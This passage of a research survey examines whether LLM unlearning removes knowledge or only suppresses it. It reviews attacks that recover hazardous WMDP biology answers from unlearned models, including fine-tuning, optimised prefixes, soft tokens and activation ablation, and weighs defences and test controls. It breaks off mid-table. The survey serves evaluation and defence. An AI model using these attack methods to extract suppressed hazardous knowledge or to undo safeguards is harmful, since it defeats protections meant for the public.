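Every recovery attack adds something to the unlearned model, such as a prompt, training examples or a set of tuned vectors. If the added material contains the missing answers, or makes them easy to guess, even a model that has truly forgotten them will give them after the attack. Feng and colleagues call this information injection, and argue that it leaves many published recoveries inconclusive. They apply the argument both to attacks that train the model and to attacks that only change the prompt, though the evidence is better for training.

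### Learning about authors the model has never met

Feng and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice version of TOFU with 2,000 questions, ten for each author in the dataset. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have called it a recovery.

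A benchmark can cause this in several ways. The training gives the model practice in answering with a letter. It also shows the model what TOFU's fictional authors tend to be like, since GPT-4 invented them all from similar instructions. The questions may also contain patterns that the model can exploit. If the correct option is the longest of the four in 40% of questions, a model that learns to pick the longest option will score 40% without knowing any facts about the authors.

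Part of the rise may be ordinary learning about the people being tested. Feng and colleagues say that each question concerns a different person, but the 2,000 questions cover only 200 authors. If they drew the training questions at random and not author by author, about 37% of the held-out questions would concern an author who also appears among 100 training questions, and with 500 training questions over 90% would. Training on one question about an author can help the model answer another, as a birthplace suggests a native language.

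A rise in performance on one part of TOFU after training on another part should be compared with a baseline, which varies by benchmark. The baseline was low for Deeb and Roger's randomly assigned birthdays, where a model that had never seen any of them stayed close to chance.

The objection is weaker against the best-known recovery of hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's accuracy by training it on ten general-biology samples. These were ordinary texts, not multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't have taught the model patterns in the test's answer options. Ten texts also seem too few to teach much biology. The objection is stronger when the training material is itself hazardous. Feng and colleagues make this distinction slightly less clear by describing the five samples in another of Łucki and colleagues' runs as harmless retain-set text, when they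 came from the forget set.

### Can 100 tokens hold the answers?

It is less obvious that a prompt can inject knowledge. Feng and colleagues examine Enhanced GCG, an attack by Łucki and colleagues that uses a model's gradients to improve a string of tokens step by step. The string goes in front of the question, because RMU disrupts the activations of everything that follows a dangerous term. Łucki and colleagues optimised a string on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model didn't. They put the same string in front of all 1,273 biology questions. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for RMU, from 29.5% to 46.0% for NPO, and from 27.9% to 49.0% for a model trained to refuse.

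Łucki and colleagues reasoned that an attack which leaves the weights alone can only reach knowledge that is still in them. Feng and colleagues reply that the string itself could hold the answers. It has 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Picking one of four options takes two bits. Rounding the test to 1,300 questions and the accuracy to 55%, they estimate that the correct answers require

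$$1{,}300 \times 0.55 \times \log_2 4 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string is therefore just big enough. In fact it is more than big enough, because this estimate ignores guessing. A string that supplied the answers to 40% of the questions and left the model to guess the rest would also produce 55% accuracy, since $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. That takes 1,040 bits. The most efficient code possible needs even less. If the four letters are equally common and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, information theory gives the minimum for an error rate of 45% as

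$$2 - H(0.45) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits per question},$$

or about 380 bits in all. The string has nearly four times that capacity.

But capacity only shows that injection is possible. A string of 100 random tokens has the same capacity and contains no answers. To store the answers, the optimiser would need a source for them, and it was given only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits.

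Call the string $x$, the six questions and their answers $D$, and the answers to the other 1,267 questions $A$. The optimiser computes $x$ from $D$, the original weights $\theta$, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and some random choices. As with rounding, processing can't add information, so

$$I(x; A) \le I(D, \theta, U(\theta); A).$$

If the information comes from $U(\theta)$, the unlearned weights still contained it and the recovery is real. The six questions could contribute at most some general patterns in the test. Choosing the best string by its test score would add very little information, since picking one of 1,000 strings conveys at most 10 bits.

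The original model could still be a source of the knowledge. The attack rewards strings for making the correct answer more likely and for bringing the unlearned model's activations closer to the original model's. Since the original model can answer many of the questions, some of its knowledge could in principle pass into the string. But the optimiser compares activations only on the six questions and their continuations, which should reveal little about 1,267 other questions. A string that makes those activations look normal again more likely bypasses RMU's disruption. Optimising a string without the original model would test this by showing how much of the gain remains.

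Another attack by Łucki and colleagues shows that how much information an attack could carry does little to settle whether it supplied the knowledge. They measured the average difference between the original and RMU models' activations at each layer, then removed that direction while the RMU model answered questions. Accuracy reached 64.7%, just above the original model's 64.4%. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number these directions could hold about two million bits. But they are only 32 averages over many texts, so they seem unlikely to contain the answers.

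### A prefix from a model that had memorised the test

Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, so that it learned the answers. They used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this copy, then put the prefix in front of the questions for the ordinary Llama model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 questions. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

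However, the ordinary model already had some of the knowledge, since it scored 39.9%, 15 points above chance. A model this small may store an answer but fail to match it to the right letter. A prefix that helped with this would raise the score without containing any answers. It is also unclear why the prefix would store answers, because the overfitted copy could already answer the questions without it.

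Any of these comparisons would help to separate injection from better elicitation:

- Optimise a prefix on the ordinary model with the same seven questions. If accuracy again reaches about 54%, the memorised answers contributed nothing.
- Let the copy memorise only half of the test. Injection should help the ordinary model more on that half.
- Let the copy memorise a scrambled answer key. If the prefix then pushes the ordinary model towards the scrambled answers, the prefix must be carrying them, because the ordinary model had no reason to prefer them.

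Without such a comparison, the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A prefix added 14 points to the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning, so some of the gain in an unlearned model may also be unrelated to unlearning. Łucki and colleagues give no score for the original Zephyr model with a prefix, so the size of that share is unknown.

### Soft tokens can produce anything

There is no serious doubt that one kind of prompt attack injects the knowledge it is meant to recover. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. A tester who has the weights can instead insert vectors of any value, known as soft tokens, and tune them with gradients until the model produces a chosen answer.

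Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied this attack to TOFU's largest forget set. They added soft tokens to each question and tuned them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still didn't give the reference answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. If unlearning had removed anything, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens than the model that still knew TOFU's fictional authors. The table gives the average number needed.

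| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with "I don't know" training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |

The most important result is in the first row, where a model that had never seen the authors gave their details as readily as one that had just been trained on them. No difference between any two models was statistically significant. Results vary a lot from question to question, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. But a test that can't distinguish a model trained on the authors from one that never saw them can't detect traces of that knowledge.

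Chen and colleagues then removed the question and tuned the soft tokens to make the model produce random strings of letters, digits and symbols. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. Some attempts failed and were restarted with a different random seed, but no string needed more than ten restarts. Each character was one of 94 possibilities, so a 150-character string contains $150 \times \log_2 94$, or about 980 bits. No model could have stored these strings, so the information must have come from the tuned soft tokens. This experiment measures how much information a prompt delivered, whereas the 1,500-bit argument shows only how much a prompt could hold.

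The finding doesn't discredit every use of soft tokens, because in this attack the tester must already know the answer and tunes new vectors for every question. If a tester instead tuned one set of vectors on some facts and tested it on unrelated ones, the vectors could not be fitted directly to the tested answers, and a recovery would be much stronger evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. Text prompts are harder to optimise than free vectors. Chen and colleagues expect them to be weaker at forcing a particular output, which could make them better for auditing.

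They also trained a classifier on the soft tokens themselves. It could tell tokens tuned on the untrained model from those tuned on the trained one, but its results on unlearned models were inconclusive. The researchers found much simpler evidence in a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter. In a chat format, it revealed the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased their prompts by hand.

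### Right letters with wrong reasons

One way to avoid injection is to train the model on data unrelated to the forgotten subject. In an informal experiment posted online in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows their accuracy on WMDP biology and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. ILU marks a modified version of a method, and IDK-AP is a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know.

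| Method | Biology before | Biology after | General before | General after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

After training on school mathematics, which can't have taught the models about pathogens, biology accuracy rose by 17 to 41 points for five of the methods and by 5 points for IDK-AP. The evidence that the method suppressed knowledge rather than removing it is especially good for RMU, because the model regained 92% of its lost accuracy while its general score fell slightly. The gradient difference result is harder to interpret because that model had dropped to chance on everything. The mathematics training seems to have restored its general ability,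 which may also explain the rise in its biology score.

The researcher also read some of the models' written answers to see whether the recovered answer letters came with sensible reasons. The main check followed a different attack, which removed a direction from the activations and raised RMU's accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%. Of the answers that changed from wrong to right, only 40% came with reasoning that supported the correct option, 23% had no supporting text, and 37% contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. For RMU with ILU, 47% of such answers looked genuine. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

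These percentages don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false, because much of the poor reasoning comes from damage that was there before the attack. On questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the attack, only 60% to 63% of the explanations looked genuine. Lucky guesses also account for some of it. A model with 53.9% accuracy that knows some answers and guesses the rest knows about 38.5% of them, and 29% of its correct answers are luck. The samples were also small. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues found that their optimised prefixes could make an RMU model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can therefore show that some knowledge is left in the weights, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could use it.

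### Controls that answer the objection

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a retain model and subtract its accuracy from that of the unlearned and original models. The recovered share is the unlearned model's remaining accuracy divided by the original model's. Skow and colleagues used the same fraction, with probability instead of accuracy, to measure knowledge left in other languages. Suppose that after the attack the unlearned model reaches 60% and the original model 80%. Without a retain model, the tester might divide the two and report a recovery of 75%. If the retain model reaches 40%, the recovered share is 50%, and if it reaches 60%, the attack has recovered nothing.

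*UNO* (2025) uses this control for models that generate images. It retrains the unlearned models and a retain model on 20 examples of the forgotten class for 50 steps, then compares how often each generates that class. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model regained more than the retain model, which suggests that the forgotten attribute was still latent. But the results differed sharply between datasets, and each comes from a single run of the attack.

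The control is practical on TOFU. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), retraining a reference model took 14.7 hours per run, less than the 18 hours for a full unlearning run. There is usually no retain model for knowledge from a model's original training, but Chen and colleagues' random strings suggest a substitute that takes less compute. A tester can run the attack with false answers as the target. If the attack produces false answers as easily as true ones, the true ones are not evidence of stored knowledge.

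A second control keeps the tested facts independent of everything the attack uses, as in Deeb and Roger's split of the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does the same by relearning from unrelated real-world facts, or from 400 questions that the model was meant to retain. It separately reports a stronger test, in which the attack has access to part of the forget set. Even one of its baselines, a version of NPO designed to prevent relearning from harmless text, rose to 58% accuracy on the forget set after relearning. But a tester can't establish independence just by keeping the questions apart. TOFU's questions are about separate fictional authors, and Phi-1.5 still improved on questions it hadn't seen.

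Feng and colleagues also recommend that testers state an injection budget, a limit on how much information the attack may add. They admit that their measures, such as counting the bits in a prompt, are crude. A bit count does not distinguish a harmless prefix from a hidden answer key, so it would also help to state which answers and models the optimiser could access. This would show, for instance, that the prompt rewriter in Rybak and colleagues' search had access to the true answer.

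Some attacks supply almost no information. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that models unlearned with gradient ascent could sometimes answer a TOFU question when prompted with only part of it. Choosing which words to delete from a 15-word question conveys at most 15 bits, and the deletion adds no words that could hint at the answer.

For longer answers, a tester can divide the length of the answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. Feng and colleagues regard a high ratio as strong evidence that the model has memorised the text, and a low one as inconclusive. On WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.5 for the original model and 1.25 for the RMU model. A ratio above 1 isn't proof, because a model can complete a predictable phrase from a short hint without having memorised it. The comparison also fails for soft tokens, because a soft token can hold far more information than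 a word.

The tester should also measure general ability before and after the attack, which would catch cases like the repaired gradient-difference model. It also helps to compare two unlearning methods from the same starting point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the rise in accuracy after relearning is hard to interpret if the models started from different accuracies, so it compares saved versions with nearly identical accuracy on the forget set and similar losses on general text from Wikipedia.

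General text may not be enough, though, because the damage can be closer to the forgotten subject. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how RMU changed the perplexity of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous material and about 100-fold on related material that the model was supposed to retain, but didn't change on Wikipedia articles. An attack that repaired only knowledge of the related material could raise the WMDP score, because a model that has regained ordinary biology knowledge can rule out some wrong options. Neither Wikipedia text nor a broad knowledge test would necessarily show that this was why the score rose.

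## Does any model pass the recovery tests?

A recovery test is informative only if a model that lacks the knowledge passes it. Chen and colleagues' soft-token attack didn't meet this condition. For knowledge from a model's original training, researchers usually have no model trained without the material to check a test on, but a few groups have now trained such models.

### Models that never read the material

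In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all of the data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach the biology tested by WMDP.

The filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 of WMDP's papers on hazardous topics. The strong filter deletes every document that contains at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter differs only in the final phase, where a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled sample, but most of the documents it flagged there were harmless.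 Even the most thorough version of the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The table gives scores as percentages. The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. For the third row, the tester doesn't give the model the list of options, and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer's text.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
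|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, without giveaway questions | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. More surprisingly, the model in the first row scored 39.9%, well above the 25% expected by chance, despite being trained on almost none of the relevant material. A model that always chose the longest option would score 46%. Clues in the options and general biology knowledge may therefore explain why two unlearned models scored above chance in Jang and colleagues' tests. A score of exactly 25% is also weaker evidence of ignorance, since a model without the relevant knowledge can still use those clues. The comparison is loose because the models differ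 and the filter missed some documents.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice training small add-on matrices. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods. They compared against circuit breaking, which trains a model to push its activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.

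This attack supplies the missing knowledge, because the training papers include the sources of WMDP's questions. It therefore measures how hard the models are to teach, which helps to interpret attacks on unlearned models. If a filtered model resists thousands of steps of training on the relevant papers, the five abstracts in Łucki and colleagues' attack are very unlikely to have taught their RMU model the biology it regained.

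Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text shows more clearly whether knowledge is absent or only suppressed, because such text contains few of the answers. It left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged but quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking.

One attack worked even on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to tune a disturbance to the models' activations, then applied it to the rest of the test. This raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but not when the answer options were hidden. They suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions from it.

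The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. This is a weakness in a safeguard, because an attacker can connect the model to a search tool. It is unsurprising as a result about forgetting, because a model that lacks information can still read it in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models' answers worse even when they had the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together.

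The people who built these models also ran the attacks, and they say other attacks might do better. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors, which is little for a determined attacker. The developers expect collecting the training text to be harder, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned the released, strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the same papers, to find out which tokens improve its biology score. Leaving out the most influential 10% raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, while leaving out a random 10% raised it by only 0.003. So at least part of the model's gain came from specific passages in the new text.

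### A second group's filtered models

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge, in models with 113 million to about one billion parameters. The researchers removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training tokens, then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering masks individual medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents.

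| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million, probably mostly because the two groups measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer questions about virology. Glarou and Jaggi's models are also much smaller, and medicine is a broader subject than the biology in WMDP. Their work is therefore an independent test of filtering rather than an attempt to replicate O'Brien and colleagues' result.

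The last column is their own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. At the largest size, the model then needed 20 times as much PubMed text as after filtering alone, with almost no loss on general text. (They had lowered the strength of the suppression at this size and made token filtering stricter.)

This result suggests that slow relearning is unreliable evidence of forgetting. The filtered model is the closest to real ignorance, yet the suppressed model took far longer to learn. Gradient ascent must have made the suppressed model harder to train, whatever it did to the model's knowledge, much as suppression slowed relearning in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar. A model can therefore pass a relearning test just because it is hard to train on the subject. Even so, two million tokens is only 0.01%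 of this model's original training data, and every model caught up during Glarou and Jaggi's attacks.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) introduced token filtering and reports that it damages other knowledge less than document filtering does and withstands adversarial fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi also found an advantage, though a modest one: token filtering took 1.3 to 2.2 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. Fine-tuning can also undo filtering outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored performance almost entirely, though larger models needed more computation.

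### Training a fresh student

Filtering has to happen before training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a way to get a similar result from a model that has already learned the material. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. For a text $x$, the student minimises

$$L = \sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)},$$

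where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$. The loss is zero when the two agree.

Only the teacher's outputs enter this formula. If the teacher stores a fact that doesn't affect its probabilities on the texts used for distillation, a student that starts from random weights can't learn it. A student that starts from the original model's weights already stores the fact, and once its outputs match the teacher's, minimizing the loss requires no further changes.

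Lee and colleagues tested this with small models of about 100 million parameters. The original model had learned English and Korean, and a retain model had learned only English. The researchers trained both the original model and a student that started from random weights to match the retain model's outputs on both languages, until there was almost no difference. Then they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and used the fastest relearning curve for each model.

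The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean much faster than the retain model, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at close to the retain model's rate. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Even a perfect match with a retain model's outputs therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

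In practice, the teacher would be an unlearned model instead of a retain model. Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on forgotten material as uncertain as possible. In every case, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retain model. However, a student can lose only the abilities that its teacher no longer shows. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where its teacher still solved 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the uncertainty method.

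A student model can also inherit traces of suppression from its teacher. If the teacher gives the true answer a conspicuously low probability, the student will learn to do the same and will then fail Deeb and Roger's criterion, even if it relearns slowly.

Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The student's starting weights are

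$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a completely new one. A larger $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, while perfect filtering would need them for all of it.

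The results were weaker on WMDP, where the researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a published model with two billion parameters, and shrank its weights by only a quarter before the repair. UNDO slowed relearning in seven kinds of attack, all run by its developers, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. This is plausible, but there is no version of Gemma trained on filtered data to show how close UNDO came to producing a model that had never learned the material.

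### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training takes fine-tuning attacks into account while it changes the model. Ordinary unlearning raises the loss on the forget set at the current weights $\theta$. Tamper-resistant training raises the loss that will remain after an attack. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_A\left[L_{\text{forget}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

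where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of retained material. The objective is nested because each evaluation contains a training run of its own. Suppose the forget loss is 6 and a hundred attack steps lower it to 2. Ordinary unlearning would count the 6 as a success. Tamper-resistant training looks at the 2 and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack ends at a higher loss. Nothing in the formula covers attacks that are longer than the simulated ones, or different in kind.

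The best-known version is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which its developers tested with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. Two later evaluations by other groups, Che and colleagues (2025) and Qi and colleagues (2024), both cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's writing and unrelated abilities. Qi and colleagues' longest attack on hazardous biology ran for 1,000 steps, while Che and colleagues' ran for only 16. TAR resisted Jang and colleagues' prompts better, though the model lost some general ability.

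O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because it was too delicate and needed too much compute. They tested a related method that combines circuit breaking with training against an attacker who disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. This method held up well against activation attacks, the kind used in its training, and even beat filtering on multiple-choice questions under those attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid it. Lee and colleagues found that two other defences also weakened as relearning went from 40 steps to 500. One adds noise to the model's representations of forgotten material, and the other looks for weights where small changes matter little.

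*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that if a defence leaves harmful knowledge in the model, an attacker may be able to extract it without fine-tuning, either by writing the opening words of the model's reply or by removing the direction in the activations that produces refusals. It recommends that developers test with these attacks as well as with fine-tuning.

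### Storing the knowledge where it can be deleted

Another approach is to control where a model stores a subject during training. In gradient routing, the developer labels some of the training text as belonging to the unwanted subject and lets that text update mainly a reserved set of weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. This deletes whatever they contained, but some of the knowledge may have ended up in other weights.

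*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested several versions of gradient routing by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original version balanced losing biology against keeping other knowledge about as well as a weak data filter, but its loss at the end of training was about what the weakly filtered model had reached after a fifth of its training. The paper's own version, SGTM, achieved a better balance than the other versions. However, these comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, and a model that only suppressed its knowledge of biology could predict biology text as badly as one that had lost it. Glarou and Jaggi list both SGTM and TAR among the methods they have yet to compare with theirs.

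*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the idea to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It routes updates into add-on modules and leaves the pretrained weights frozen. This makes it suitable for its intended purpose of removing behaviors learned in later training, but deleting a module can't remove anything the model learned earlier.

### ERUF's own diagnostics

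Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, claim something close to erasure for ERUF, a method that makes an already trained model forget a person, such as a famous singer. ERUF records the model's activations on prompts about that person and on prompts about others, and takes the average difference as the person's "signature". Whenever the activations point strongly in the signature's direction, ERUF shrinks their component along it. It then trains a small add-on to reproduce the suppressed behaviour without this intervention.

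Mahmood and colleagues classify the result using two measures. One is the percentage of replies that name the person. The other, EL10, is the total probability of words associated with the person over the first ten steps of a reply, divided by the same total before unlearning. If a model rarely names the person but its EL10 is above 1, they call the result obfuscation.

| Model | Replies naming the person (%) | EL10 | Classification |
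|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 0.02 | attenuated |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1 | 0.02 | attenuated |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5 | 0.04 | attenuated |
| Llama 8B | 1.1 | 0.05 | attenuated |
| Mistral 3B | 0.5 | 0.05 | attenuated |
| Qwen 3B | 0.4 | 1.46 | obfuscation |
| Llama 3B | 0.0 | 3.06 | obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.0 | 6.19 | obfuscation |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 11.03 | obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6 | 15.39 | unstable |

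ERUF therefore met its own standard in five of ten models. It failed in some versions of Llama and Qwen and in both DeepSeek models. (The value for Qwen 3B varied so much between runs that it could belong in either group.)

The five successes are also less secure than the word "attenuated" suggests. Mahmood and colleagues treat EL10 as a sign of what happens inside the model, but they compute it from output probabilities. Part of ERUF's training directly lowers the probability of the person's name and of the original model's factual answers. When the researchers left out either of these two targets, EL10 rose above 1 on Llama 8B. EL10 may therefore mostly reflect how well the training lowered those probabilities.

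They also attacked the Llama 8B model with prompts of their own, including aliases, descriptions, other languages and questions with the name masked. The recovery rate fell from 63.9% before unlearning to 20.2% after, but was still about a third for multilingual prompts and for prompts that pressed the model to answer. Questions from RWKU, another group's benchmark, recovered much more. For four singers, the average word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on ordinary questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank questions. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score only fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Mahmood and colleagues don't claim irreversible deletion, and say adversarial fine-tuning might recover more.

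## Why is one test protocol not enough?

If a test recovers the supposedly forgotten information even once, the claim that it was removed is false, provided the tester has ruled out lucky guesses and the possibility that the test itself supplied the information. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of removal, because a different attack might have worked.

A failure still counts for something, and how much depends on how often the attack succeeds when there is knowledge to find. Suppose a tester considers removal and suppression equally likely, and the attack recovers suppressed facts 80% of the time. After a failure, the probability of suppression is

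$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 1}\approx 17\%.$$

If the attack recovers suppressed facts only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model still contains them from 50% to 47%. To estimate the success rate, the tester needs a model known to contain suppressed facts, like the one in which Deeb and Roger confined birthdays to half of the layers. Without that estimate, the tester can't tell whether a failed attack is strong evidence of forgetting or almost none.

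### No leaks in forty questions

Suppose one attack on 40 independent questions produces no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{40}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%.$$

A model that leaks one fact in 14 could therefore produce this result. To bring the upper limit on the leak rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 questions without a leak.

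The limit is higher if the questions aren't independent. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about only two authors. If a method forgets either everything or nothing about each author, the tester has two observations, and the limit rises to $1-\sqrt{0.05}$, or 78%. The right figure probably lies between the limit for 40 independent questions and 78%.

No similar calculation covers attacks that the tester didn't try, because nobody can sample at random from all possible attacks the way they can from the questions that matter. Success rates varied widely even among the eight prompt suites that Gupta and colleagues ran on the same 40 questions.

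### Letters, texts and written answers

The result also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. One WMDP question asks which animal a study of chronic kidney failure used, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options. Feng and colleagues compare several ways to score such a question.

Letter scoring, WMDP's usual method, puts all four options in the prompt and takes the most probable letter. In text scoring, the tester gives the model the question $q$ and computes the average log-probability per token of each option's text $a$,

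$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q),$$

then takes the option with the highest value. In free generation, the model writes an answer and the tester checks whether it matches the correct one. Free generation is the hardest of the three, because the right answer has to beat everything else the model might write, and not only three alternatives. Guessing gives 25% in the first two formats and close to zero in the third.

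Feng and colleagues used these scores to test the 100-token prefix that Łucki and colleagues had optimised. With the prefix, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when they scored the answer letters and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. They conclude that the attack may overstate how much the model knows.

It is unclear what the paper's 26.3% measures, because the text describes a check of open-ended answers while a caption describes text scoring. If it comes from text scoring, it is at chance level, and the prefix recovered nothing in that format. If it comes from free generation, it could be a substantial recovery, depending on how well the original model does in the same format. Even a model that has unlearned nothing can score lower without the answer options, as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did.

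Relearning showed a similar difference between scoring methods. After fine-tuning on retained biology, the unlearned models came close to the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, and the gap was largest for NPO. The format of the relearning data also mattered. Feng and colleagues retrained two models, one that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with NPO and one that had unlearned research papers with RMU, on both kinds of text. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. However, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of format and method because it used each method with only one unlearning format.

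They also searched for short strings that make a model give the correct answer, using 100 biology questions and three definitions of success:

| What the model has to do | RMU compared with the original model | NPO compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
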